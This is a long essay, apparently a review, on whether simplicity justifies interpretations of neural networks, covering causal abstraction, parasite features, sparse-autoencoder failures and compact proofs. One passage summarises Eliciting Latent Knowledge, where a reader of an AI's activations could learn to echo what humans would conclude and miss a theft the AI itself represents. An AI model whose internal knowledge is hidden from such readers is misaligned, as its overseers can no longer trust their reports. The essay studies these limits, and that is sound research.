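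Geiger and colleagues read the theorem from Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's argument, because it holds even when activation swaps test what would have happened otherwise and each variable has its own part of the translated activation. Causal requirements like these therefore don't rule out the unwanted interpretations as long as the translation is unrestricted.

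Tyler Millhouse's *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, published in 2019, adds the missing restriction. Millhouse compares rival interpretations of a physical system by the Kolmogorov complexity of the mapping between the system and the abstract machine. The mapping for a pocket calculator is short, because one rule about voltages applies to every part at every moment. For the rock, we have to say which physical state counts as which program state at each step, so a run of a million steps needs about a million entries. (The exact lengths depend on the language, as always with Kolmogorov complexity, but the difference here is huge.)

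Millhouse drew on Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. Dennett held that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than an item-by-item list, even if the description gets some items wrong. On that view, an interpretation of the rock that is as long as the rock's history doesn't describe a pattern in the rock.

Swinburne treated simplicity as evidence about a truth that doesn't depend on how simple our theories are. For Millhouse, a simple mapping is part of what makes it true that the calculator is adding, so there is no further fact about the rock's computations that a complicated mapping could capture. A critic may reply that this only stipulates how to use the word "computes". But anyone who wants to say that a calculator adds and a rock doesn't needs some such condition, and the causal conditions were not enough.

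### Simplicity and the possibility of error

Instead of adopting Millhouse's solution, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some suitable translation exists, because the translation lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they hold that not every algorithm implemented in this sense explains how the network works.

They illustrate this with two circuits for the task with two pairs. One circuit compares the left pair, compares the right pair, and then compares the two results. The other compares the left pair and separately computes the final answer from all four items. No part of the second circuit computes "right pair same?". But the right pair matches exactly when the left comparison agrees with the final answer, so a simple translation recovers that variable and makes the first circuit's algorithm fit. However, to change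 "left pair same?" without changing "right pair same?", a researcher has to rewire the part of the second circuit that computes the final answer. Most people would say that the second circuit does not really use the first circuit's algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues trace that reaction to what we expect from an explanation. If we cared only about a fixed list of inputs and outputs, the translation would be as good as any. Usually we want to predict what the network will do with new inputs, or after more training. Someone who thinks a child has learned the pairs algorithm will expect the child to cope when the pictures change from faces to arrows, since she only needs to judge whether two arrows match. That prediction is reliable only if the algorithm's variables correspond to something the system uses for new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps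 help predict how language models behave on variants of a task, and they think this may partly justify the preference for such maps.

They also suggest why a simple algorithm may be a good first guess. A learner that generalises well probably has to find a compact solution to the task, and a person describing the task also looks for a compact solution. This argument relies on the claim that training tends to produce simple mechanisms. The evidence for that claim, described earlier, is mixed, so this argument is weaker than the one from the eight activations.

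Simplicity may also help settle what a network represents. Following a list of criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, one of the three authors, Geiger and colleagues say that part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. The last condition is hard to meet if every interpretation must fit perfectly. Suppose one part of a network is active whenever two shapes match, and also for one particular pair that doesn't match, which makes the network give the wrong answer. There are two ways to interpret this part:

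- It represents "same shape", and makes a mistake about one pair.
- It represents "same shape, or this particular pair", and makes no mistakes.

The longer interpretation fits better, but under it nothing the network does counts as an error. We can say the network was wrong about the pair only if we prefer the simpler, less accurate interpretation. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues interpreted a feature as representing Arabic script, but it was inactive on the prefix "al-". We can call this a failure to detect Arabic only if we prefer the short description to one that lists the exception.

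There are other ways to make room for error besides simplicity. Geiger and colleagues point out that if a larger system treats the network's answer about that pair as a mistake and corrects it, this also supports "same shape". Other philosophers appeal to what a part has the function of detecting. The advantage of simplicity is that a researcher can apply it with only the trained network, but she still needs to decide how many exceptions an interpretation may leave out.

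### False matches with linear maps

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps, like unrestricted ones, can connect things that the network keeps separate.

A small example shows how. Suppose a language model stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". It stores the number of the verb as n, which is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and nothing in the model makes n depend on g. Now take the linear map

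(g, n) → (g, n − g).

For "The man next to the counter", g and n are both −1, so the map gives (−1, 0). A researcher replaces the first entry with its value for "The woman next to the counter", which is 1, and keeps the 0. Translating back gives g = 1 and n = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model continues with "are". n changed with g only because of the map, but the result makes gender appear to control whether the verb is plural.

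Sutter and colleagues found such a match in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They tested the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Their maps rotate the activation and then apply a linear transformation to only two of the resulting numbers. Swapping one of those two numbers strongly shifted the verb toward the form the rule requires. They call the result a parasite feature because it links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

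The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has a variable for this, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using the maps, the researchers found two directions that produced such changes. But when they removed both directions from the activations, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this doesn't prove that the directions are unused, but it is good evidence that addition doesn't depend on them. The model may still represent the carried one in some other way.

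Rotations alone were much less successful at both tasks, so a stricter limit would have prevented most of the trouble. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations can produce parasite features under stronger conditions. A stricter limit also increases the risk of missing a variable that the network stores in a complicated way. A researcher can often do better by checking a proposed match directly, as Sutter and colleagues did when they removed the two directions.

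### Choosing the limit

The argument from the eight activations shows that we need some limit, but not which one. We can narrow the choice by testing maps on networks with random weights. If a map can fit an algorithm to such a network, its success on the trained network is poor evidence that training produced the algorithm. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks work in much the same way. This test doesn't determine the exact limit, because a map that fails on the random network might still supply part of the ability it appears to find in the trained one.

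Gauderis and colleagues include the description of how a network's parts relate to human concepts in the length of an explanation, so their measure also penalises complicated maps between the two. A lookup table that imposes an algorithm on a random network would make the explanation very long. This makes the limit on complexity a matter of degree, but someone still has to decide how long is too long.

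A harder problem is that the simplest reader may be the wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, imagines an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. The owners want to train a reader that answers questions about the vault from the system's activations. They train it on cases in which people can tell from the cameras whether the diamond is safe. At least two readers would get all of these cases right:

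- One translates the system's own representation of where the diamond is.
- The other works out what a person watching the cameras would say.

The two readers disagree if a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of a camera. If the system represents the diamond as gone, the first reader reports the theft and the second reports that nothing is wrong.

A simplicity prior favours the shorter reader, which could easily be the one that predicts human judgement. If the system represents the world in terms very unlike ours, translating them into a statement about a diamond may take a longer program than predicting what people would say, especially if the system already contains a model of people that the reader can use. If the translator takes 5,000 bits and the predictor 3,000, the prior odds are 2^2000 to 1 in favour of the predictor. More training cases of the same kind would not help,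 because both readers agree on every case that people can judge correctly.

In the example with the eight activations, a limit on complexity excluded readers that did too much of the computation themselves. Here the unwanted reader is simple enough to fall within the limit. A researcher might rule it out by altering only what the system represents about the cameras and testing whether the reader's output changes, but she must already know how to find that representation.

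## How do interpretations chosen for simplicity fare when tested?

Most tests of simple interpretations concern sparse autoencoders, and a bad result can have several causes. The true interpretation may be complicated, which would count against simplicity in general. It may be simple but not sparse, which would count only against sparsity as a measure of simplicity. Or the sparsest interpretation may be right, and training may have failed to find it.

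### Absorption

Artificial data give the clearest tests because researchers choose the features, so they know the right answer. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) made activations by adding up four features, represented as perpendicular directions, and trained an SAE with four dictionary entries on these activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. It failed when one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), just as the word "short" occurs only where a word starts with S.

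In their experiment the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. Each feature has strength 1 when present, and we can take every entry's direction to have length 1. The sparsity penalty then rewards the wrong answer:

1. An SAE with the right features has one active entry on the 20% of inputs that contain only the parent, and two on the 5% that contain both. The L1 penalty is proportional to the average total strength, which is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30.
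2. The SAE could instead point the child's entry halfway between the two features, and turn the parent's entry off whenever the child is present.
3. Parent and child together make a vector of length √2, or about 1.41, so the new entry can reproduce both with a strength of 1.41. The average total strength is now 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27.
4. Both versions reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the penalty decides between them, and it is lower for the second.

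The trained SAE learned the second version. One of its entries seems to mean "starts with S" but is inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the child's entry has absorbed the parent's direction.

They found the same thing in an SAE that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma 2. One entry was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where an entry for that word was active instead. Removing the "short" entry had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" direction out of that entry, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. So the model represented the first letter of "short" along the usual direction, but the SAE included that direction in the entry for the word. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available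 ones, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. It may also explain why the feature for Arabic script was inactive on the prefix "al-".

Absorption counts against sparsity more than against simplicity in general. With a separate code for each entry, the wrong version also has the shorter description, at 1.008 bits per input compared with 1.098 for the right version. But a hierarchical code like the earlier one for animals and birds describes the right version in 0.992 bits, the same as the best joint code for the wrong version. Using description length can therefore remove the reward for absorption, but it doesn't penalize absorption.

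### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that trying to prevent absorption with a smaller dictionary, which has no spare entries for words like "short", leads to a different mistake.

Suppose the SAE has a single entry, which reads and writes the same direction. The parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on another 10%. If the entry points exactly along the parent, the SAE misses the child, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the entry about 17 degrees towards the child reduces the error to 0.07. The tilted entry adds a little of the child to every input that contains the parent. This slightly increases the error on the three-quarters of those inputs where the child is absent, but reduces it by more on the quarter where the child is present.

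Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. The SAE hedges because it has too few entries, and representing two features badly gives a lower squared error than representing one well. With enough entries, it learned correlated features correctly. The sparsity penalty isn't the cause, since the minimum stays in the same place with or without it. When the two features were merely correlated, so that the child sometimes occurred alone, a strong enough penalty eliminated the hedging.

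To test for hedging in language models, researchers trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 entries, added 64 new entries to each, and continued training. If the old entries had each represented one feature, adding more should not have changed them. But the old entries' directions shifted along those of the new entries by more than chance would explain. The shift occurred in every dictionary but was far larger in those with 4,096 entries or fewer.

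A small dictionary is simple in that it posits few entities, so hedging results from that kind of simplicity, just as absorption results from sparsity. The Matryoshka SAE, which requires the first few dictionary entries to reconstruct the activation by themselves, reduces absorption but increases hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved it by adjusting the weight on each part of the dictionary, though both problems remained. The right interpretation in both examples consists of two directions, so neither problem shows that it is complicated.

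### Recovering thousands of known features

Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. They gave every SAE 3,200 entries and set it to use 20 at a time, so its assumptions matched the data about as well as possible.

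Three of the four designs still recovered almost none of the directions, even though they explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider reasonably good. One of the three, the popular BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200. It limits the average number of active entries over a batch of inputs, so one input can use more than another. The fourth, TopK, allows exactly 20 active entries for every input, and it recovered 99.9% of the directions.

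The data were sparse by construction, so the three failures are not evidence against a sparse description being the true one. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its hard limit leaves fewer alternatives for training to find. On this account, the strictest simplicity constraint also gave the most accurate result.

TopK did worse when some features were much rarer than others, as they are in practice. The most common feature could occur on 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. The recovered features were nearly always the most common ones, because representing a feature that hardly ever occurs does little to reduce an SAE's reconstruction error. The absence of a rare but dangerous behaviour from a dictionary is therefore not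 evidence that the model lacks it.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) analyses more generally the assumptions built into each design. In an ordinary SAE, an entry is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so the design suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK separates concepts by their angle and gives each input the same number of active entries, so it can struggle with concepts that need different numbers of dimensions. On data that broke these assumptions, the SAEs missed concepts. A new design that measured distances instead of angles and let the number of active entries vary recovered some of them.

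All these designs favor sparse descriptions, but they differ in which sparse descriptions they allow. Their success therefore depends on local facts about the activations, as Sober and Norton would expect. The synthetic data came from a formula, not a network, so recovering the directions shows that an SAE can describe such data correctly, but not what a network would do with those directions.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

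Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but if sparsity identified them, SAEs of different sizes should at least find compatible features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using SAEs for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 dictionary entries. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete, and none of its units can be broken down further.

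To test completeness, they added entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call SAE stitching. Adding an entry unlike anything in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. Adding an entry similar to an existing one usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. In that case they swapped the related entries instead.

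Of the 1,536 entries in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE, which had 768 entries. One of the 657 was for the phrase "make sure". On inputs where this entry was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, and the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

Larger SAEs also combine features that smaller ones keep apart, like the entries for "red square" described earlier, so researchers can't simply use the largest SAE they can train. To check for this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. The meta-SAE described each direction as a combination of about four parts from a list of 2,304. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model shown only such a list of parts picked the right entry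 out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of SAEs of about the meta-SAE's size.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance among the directions, and the model may also use the Einstein direction as a single unit. The meta-SAE's parts were also chosen for sparsity, so the experiment can't show that they are more fundamental than the whole. It does show that a preference for sparsity doesn't settle how finely to divide a representation. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Another measure of simplicity might do better, and the shortest-description rule behind MDL-SAEs does at least select a size.

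### Different random seeds

Even when the size stays the same, the result depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then matched each entry in one SAE with an entry in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions the two entries read and between the directions they write. (Identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)

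Two SAEs with 32,768 entries each for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear interpretations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trained only one SAE would have missed interpretable features without knowing it.

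Features were more stable when Paulo and Belrose used SAEs with an L1 penalty, and earlier studies of small SAEs of that type had found over 90% agreement. The overlap also increased with longer training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the objective's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. The sparsest accurate dictionary might therefore be unique even though training rarely finds it, but that wouldn't justify trusting the dictionary that training did find.

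Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Most appeared in almost every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. This is much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the model was different, the dictionary had half as many entries as those Paulo and Belrose used for Pythia, and the comparison used only decoder directions.

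The stable features also mattered more. Because they were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones when comparing their effects. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often corresponded to phrases and grammatical roles.

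The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they spanned a similar region of activation space each time, so they were not just noise. If activations fill a plane evenly, two SAEs may learn different pairs of axes that describe the same plane. Saying that the model uses this plane would then be simpler and more reproducible than listing axes. For these features, the seed experiments count against the assumption that the simple units are single directions, but a simple description may still exist.

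### Networks with random weights

A stable feature might still have nothing to do with what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced all the weights of several Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomised models. They then had a language model describe what activated each entry, and scored the descriptions by how well the language model could use them to recognise the tokens that activated the entry.

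The scores for random networks were often close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. In a control, a trained model received new random numbers in place of a token's usual input vector each time the token occurred, and scores fell to about chance. The method therefore finds apparent meaning in networks that have learned nothing, although it doesn't find it everywhere.

Many of the descriptions may well be true. One entry for an untrained network was active on the word "papers" and another on "trainers". A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, and only a few words are near any given place in a text. Heap and colleagues suggest that such a network may preserve, or even amplify, the sparse structure of its input, though they leave the exact cause open. If they are right, a sparse world can produce sparse activations without any learning.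 The success of a sparse description would then be poor evidence that networks learn simple functions because the world is simple, which is a step in the transfer argument.

Defenders of SAEs can point out that in trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract features, while in random networks they kept responding to one or a few. The scores did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues stress that they do not rule out SAEs finding more in trained networks. Bricken and colleagues had found that the scores did separate trained from random networks with one layer, and in another study SAEs found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess than in random ones. The results therefore count against using a high average score as evidence of learned features, but not against using sparsity or simplicity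 as a guide to them.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 and compared them with three kinds of handicapped SAE:

- In one, the directions that the entries write stayed at their random starting values.
- In another, the directions that the entries read stayed random, so training could choose only how strong a signal each entry needed and what it wrote.
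- In the "soft-frozen" version, each written direction could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as the ordinary ones. They explained 79% of the variance compared with 85%, and scored 0.87 compared with 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted their activity. When a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single entry, they scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72. In the last test, the researchers edited a model's knowledge, for instance by changing the country it associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city. The soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

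However, soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound, because training can still adapt each entry a great deal. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. SAEs with completely fixed directions did clearly worse on some tests. They explained only 58% to 60% of the variance and mostly scored about 0.6 on editing. When the fixed directions were those that entries read, only about 30% of the entries had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

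The exception was recognising concepts, where the SAEs with fixed random written directions scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance, which is another case of the flexible reader problem. They present their results as a criticism of the standard tests, not of SAEs as such. The comparison shows that many different sparse dictionaries can pass the same tests, but because the ordinary and handicapped SAEs were equally sparse, it provides little evidence about whether sparsity is a good guide to the truth.

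### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Friedman and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplifications other than sparsity. They trained small transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations, either by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most or by grouping similar vectors and replacing each with the centre of its group. They then compared the outputs of the simplified and original models.

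The simplified models matched the originals closely on inputs like those in training, but less closely on new kinds of input, such as brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly. In other cases it did better than the original, which also makes it a poor guide to the original's behavior.

Suppose a transformer uses one direction only for brackets more than ten levels deep, and the researcher's examples never go beyond ten. That direction doesn't vary on those examples, so removing it makes the description simpler without making it less accurate on them, whether simplicity is measured by description length, sparsity or number of components. Of all the tests in this area, this one is the most damaging to simplicity in general, because no choice of measure would avoid the problem. A more complicated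 interpretation fitted to the same examples might also get the deeper brackets wrong. The remedy is to test the interpretation on different inputs.

### Interpretations confirmed by intervention

Some sparse interpretations have passed demanding tests. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they raised the feature far above its usual strength, the model described itself as the bridge. A purely accidental pattern in the activations would be unlikely to have such a specific effect.

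In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then looked through the SAE features that influenced the classifier, and the researchers switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. The classifier became much more accurate on biographies where gender and profession were unrelated. Here, short interpretations of individual features correctly predicted what would happen on a new kind of data.

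The absorption experiments also include a success of this kind. Chanin and colleagues found the direction for "starts with S" with a linear probe, and removing it from a single entry had the effect they expected. Their hypothesis was very simple, with one direction for one property, and it was more accurate than the SAE's division of the same information. *Feature Hedging* cites two later studies in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods. In one, linear probes recognised concepts better than SAEs even with very few training examples. In the other, SAEs did worse than other methods at both recognising concepts and steering a model's behaviour. These comparisons aren't quite equal, because probes have the advantage of labelled examples. But they are a reason to separate simplicity from sparsity, since the SAEs that did worse use large sparse dictionaries.

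There is still little evidence that simpler decompositions predict the effects of interventions better than complicated ones. Gerasimov and colleagues came close to providing some when they found that features that recur across seeds have larger effects when removed, but a feature can recur without being simple. The earlier comparison between parameter decomposition and transcoders was inconclusive. Most other studies compare one sparse method with another, so they can't show what the preference for sparsity contributes.

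### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a simplicity prior would start with networks whose internal mechanisms are known. The toy networks on which Braun and colleagues tested parameter decomposition are better suited to this than the artificial activations in the absorption study, which had known features but no later layers that used them. The test should also include networks with complicated mechanisms, like the one that memorised birthdays, because testing only simple mechanisms can't show whether a preference for simplicity leads to wrong interpretations of complicated ones.

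The researcher would then use some interventions to choose interpretations and others to score them. Suppose a short interpretation gives a probability of 0.8 to each result that occurs, and one eight bits longer gives 0.9. Each result favours the longer one by log₂(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.17 bits, so after 48 results the evidence outweighs the prior's eight-bit preference for the shorter one. If the longer interpretation is usually right in such cases, the prior was too strong. The interventions used for scoring should include unfamiliar inputs, given what happened with the nested brackets.

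Finally, the test should compare different priors by giving the same data to a method that prefers sparsity, one that prefers short descriptions, one that prefers something unrelated to simplicity, and one with partly random components. Each should have an equal opportunity to fit the data. If they all predict the new interventions equally well, the simple interpretation's success is no evidence for the prior that selected it.

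The networks in such a test would still differ from the ones people care about. Researchers who build a network by hand tend to give it a tidy mechanism, whereas the trained network that drew the skull had an untidy one. A prior that did well on hand-built networks would need further testing on trained ones, where researchers can check an interpretation's predictions but have no known mechanism to compare it with.

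## Can simplicity be a working assumption or a goal instead of a belief?

The tests so far don't settle whether simpler interpretations are more often true. But a researcher can look for a simple interpretation without believing it is the most likely. She may only hope that it exists, or want it because it would be useful.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability depends on a hope of this kind, the explanatory optimism mentioned earlier. The strong form of the conjecture is that people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of its important behaviour. Both forms apply only to intelligences that contain explanatory knowledge and belong to some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for later work to define.

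The conjecture would be false if capable networks relied mainly on alien concepts, which nobody can translate into human terms. A merely unfamiliar concept doesn't count, since people can learn it with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that, just as any computer can simulate any other, people might be able to understand any intelligence of the right class if they have enough time and aids such as external memory. They give no argument for this and invite others to prove or refute it.

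Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't justify a simplicity prior. People with enough time and good notes can understand very long explanations, such as proofs hundreds of pages long. And a network that has a short, accurate interpretation may also have other short interpretations that have passed every test so far but are wrong. Explanatory optimism is therefore a reason to keep searching, but not a reason to believe the first short interpretation found.

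### Luckiness functions

Gauderis and colleagues build this hope into their code, which favours representations that people are likely to understand. Normally this would express a belief that such representations are more probable. For readers who don't share the belief, they suggest a luckiness function. This gives each hypothesis θ a weight v(θ), which is large if the researcher would like to be able to describe that hypothesis briefly, however probable it is. In one standard version, the description of data x takes

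−log₂ max_θ [P(x | θ) × v(θ)] + log₂ C

bits, where C is the same for all data. If she is lucky and a hypothesis with a large weight fits the data well, the description is short.

Comparing two simple codes shows what we gain or lose by hoping for a tidy decomposition, without estimating how likely one is. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible decompositions, of which 16 are tidy. A neutral code uses 10 bits to identify any of them. A code that favors tidy decompositions uses a 0 followed by 4 bits for a tidy one, and a 1 followed by the original 10 bits for any other. Compared with the neutral code, it uses 5 fewer bits if the right decomposition is tidy and 1 more bit if it is untidy.

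Gauderis and colleagues therefore say that a mistaken hope only makes the code less efficient and leaves its worst-case guarantees intact. That is true of description length, but they also use length to choose between interpretations that meet the error limit, and a one-bit difference can change that choice. Suppose the limit is 5%, an untidy decomposition has an error of 0.1%, and a tidy one has an error of 4%. A code that favors neither gives both 10 bits. A code that favors tidy decompositions gives the tidy one 5 bits and the untidy one 11, so the researcher chooses the less accurate decomposition because she hoped for a tidy one. She can still use it, but she shouldn't treat its shorter description as evidence that it is true.

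### When compression fails

Gauderis and colleagues add that it is informative when the hope fails. If a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, no attempt to compress them will succeed under a code that matches human understanding, and the absence of a successful compression indicates that there is no simpler interpretation. But a researcher can observe only that her own search didn't find a compression, which doesn't establish that none exists.

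Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a network has a short interpretation, and that her search would find it 95% of the time if it exists. If the search fails, the chance that a short interpretation exists drops to about 5%. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 41%. Real searches can do much worse. For example, one SAE found only 3 of 3,200 known directions.

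The coding scheme can also miss a pattern that exists. An ordinary file-compression program finds no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program can print them.

A researcher can test her search by planting known mechanisms in similar networks and counting how many it recovers. If the search usually recovers them but finds nothing in the real network, that is good evidence that the real network has no short mechanism of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about kinds of mechanism she didn't plant.

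### Compact proofs

A good interpretation can also save a measurable amount of computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used interpretations to prove that networks reach at least a certain accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. Running a network on every input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

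They interpret the network as attending more to larger numbers and copying the number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. A proof can use such facts to avoid checking most inputs. For any part of the network the interpretation leaves out, the proof assumes the values that would reduce accuracy the most.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
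|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole interpretation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without a trick for parts that hardly vary | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

If the proof is right about the network's structure, the unexplained dimensions are the values one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully.

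Checking only inputs with at most three different numbers takes about four million times less work than checking everything, and the guarantee drops by less than five percentage points. The last two proofs take about the same amount of work, but using the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary doubles the guarantee. Some proofs replace the network's attention scores with a single simple pattern, and their guarantees tended to be higher for networks whose real scores were closer to that pattern. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

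A researcher doesn't have to believe an interpretation to use it this way. If the interpretation is wrong, the guarantee will be low but still true.

The length of these proofs is the number of operations they take, which is another measure of simplicity. It can differ sharply from description length. For example, "run the network on every input" is very short to state but produces the longest proof.

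An interpretation can be good even when its guarantee is low. Suppose an interpretation ignores 100 small effects, each shifting a score up or down by 0.01. If they are independent, their sum will typically be around 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to allow for 1.0. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, the fact that small errors mostly cancel is an important fact about many networks that has no simple interpretation.

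Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, but they say that getting useful guarantees for much larger models is an open problem.

### The dispute over group operations

Compact proofs have also helped to judge between the contradictory mechanisms that the two teams proposed for the same task. In that task, a small network has to combine two elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into one. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, and doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as some single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and has to give the single equivalent one.

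Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and converts the product back into a rearrangement. The circle method for modular addition is a special case of this. They confirmed their account by removing parts of the network. Stander and colleagues recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded instead that the network works with cosets. One coset consists of the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. A neuron that responds identically to all 24 carries information about where the first object goes.

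In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both teams had overlooked. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of them. The main example has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The network scores a possible answer by adding up contributions from the pairs. For the correct answer, the vectors in every contributing pair point partly away from each other, which raises the score. For a wrong answer, the vectors in some pairs line up, which lowers it.

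This explains both teams' findings. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described carry out the rearrangements. A neuron's response to each input depends only on where the matrix sends one vector, so the response is the same for all 24 rearrangements that send that vector to the same place. These 24 form one of the cosets that Stander and colleagues described.

To test the interpretations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of the network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly, then calculated how far it scores the correct answer above the others and how much the real network's scores could differ. If, for example, the correct answer leads by at least 4 points in the idealised network and the difference could reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

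For the 120 rearrangements, proofs based on the new interpretation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than checking every input. This speed advantage grows with the size of the group, because doubling the number of elements takes about eight times as much work for checking every input but only about four times as much for these proofs. The proof based on cosets gave no useful guarantee. For one example network, it guaranteed 0% accuracy, compared with 100% for the new interpretation.

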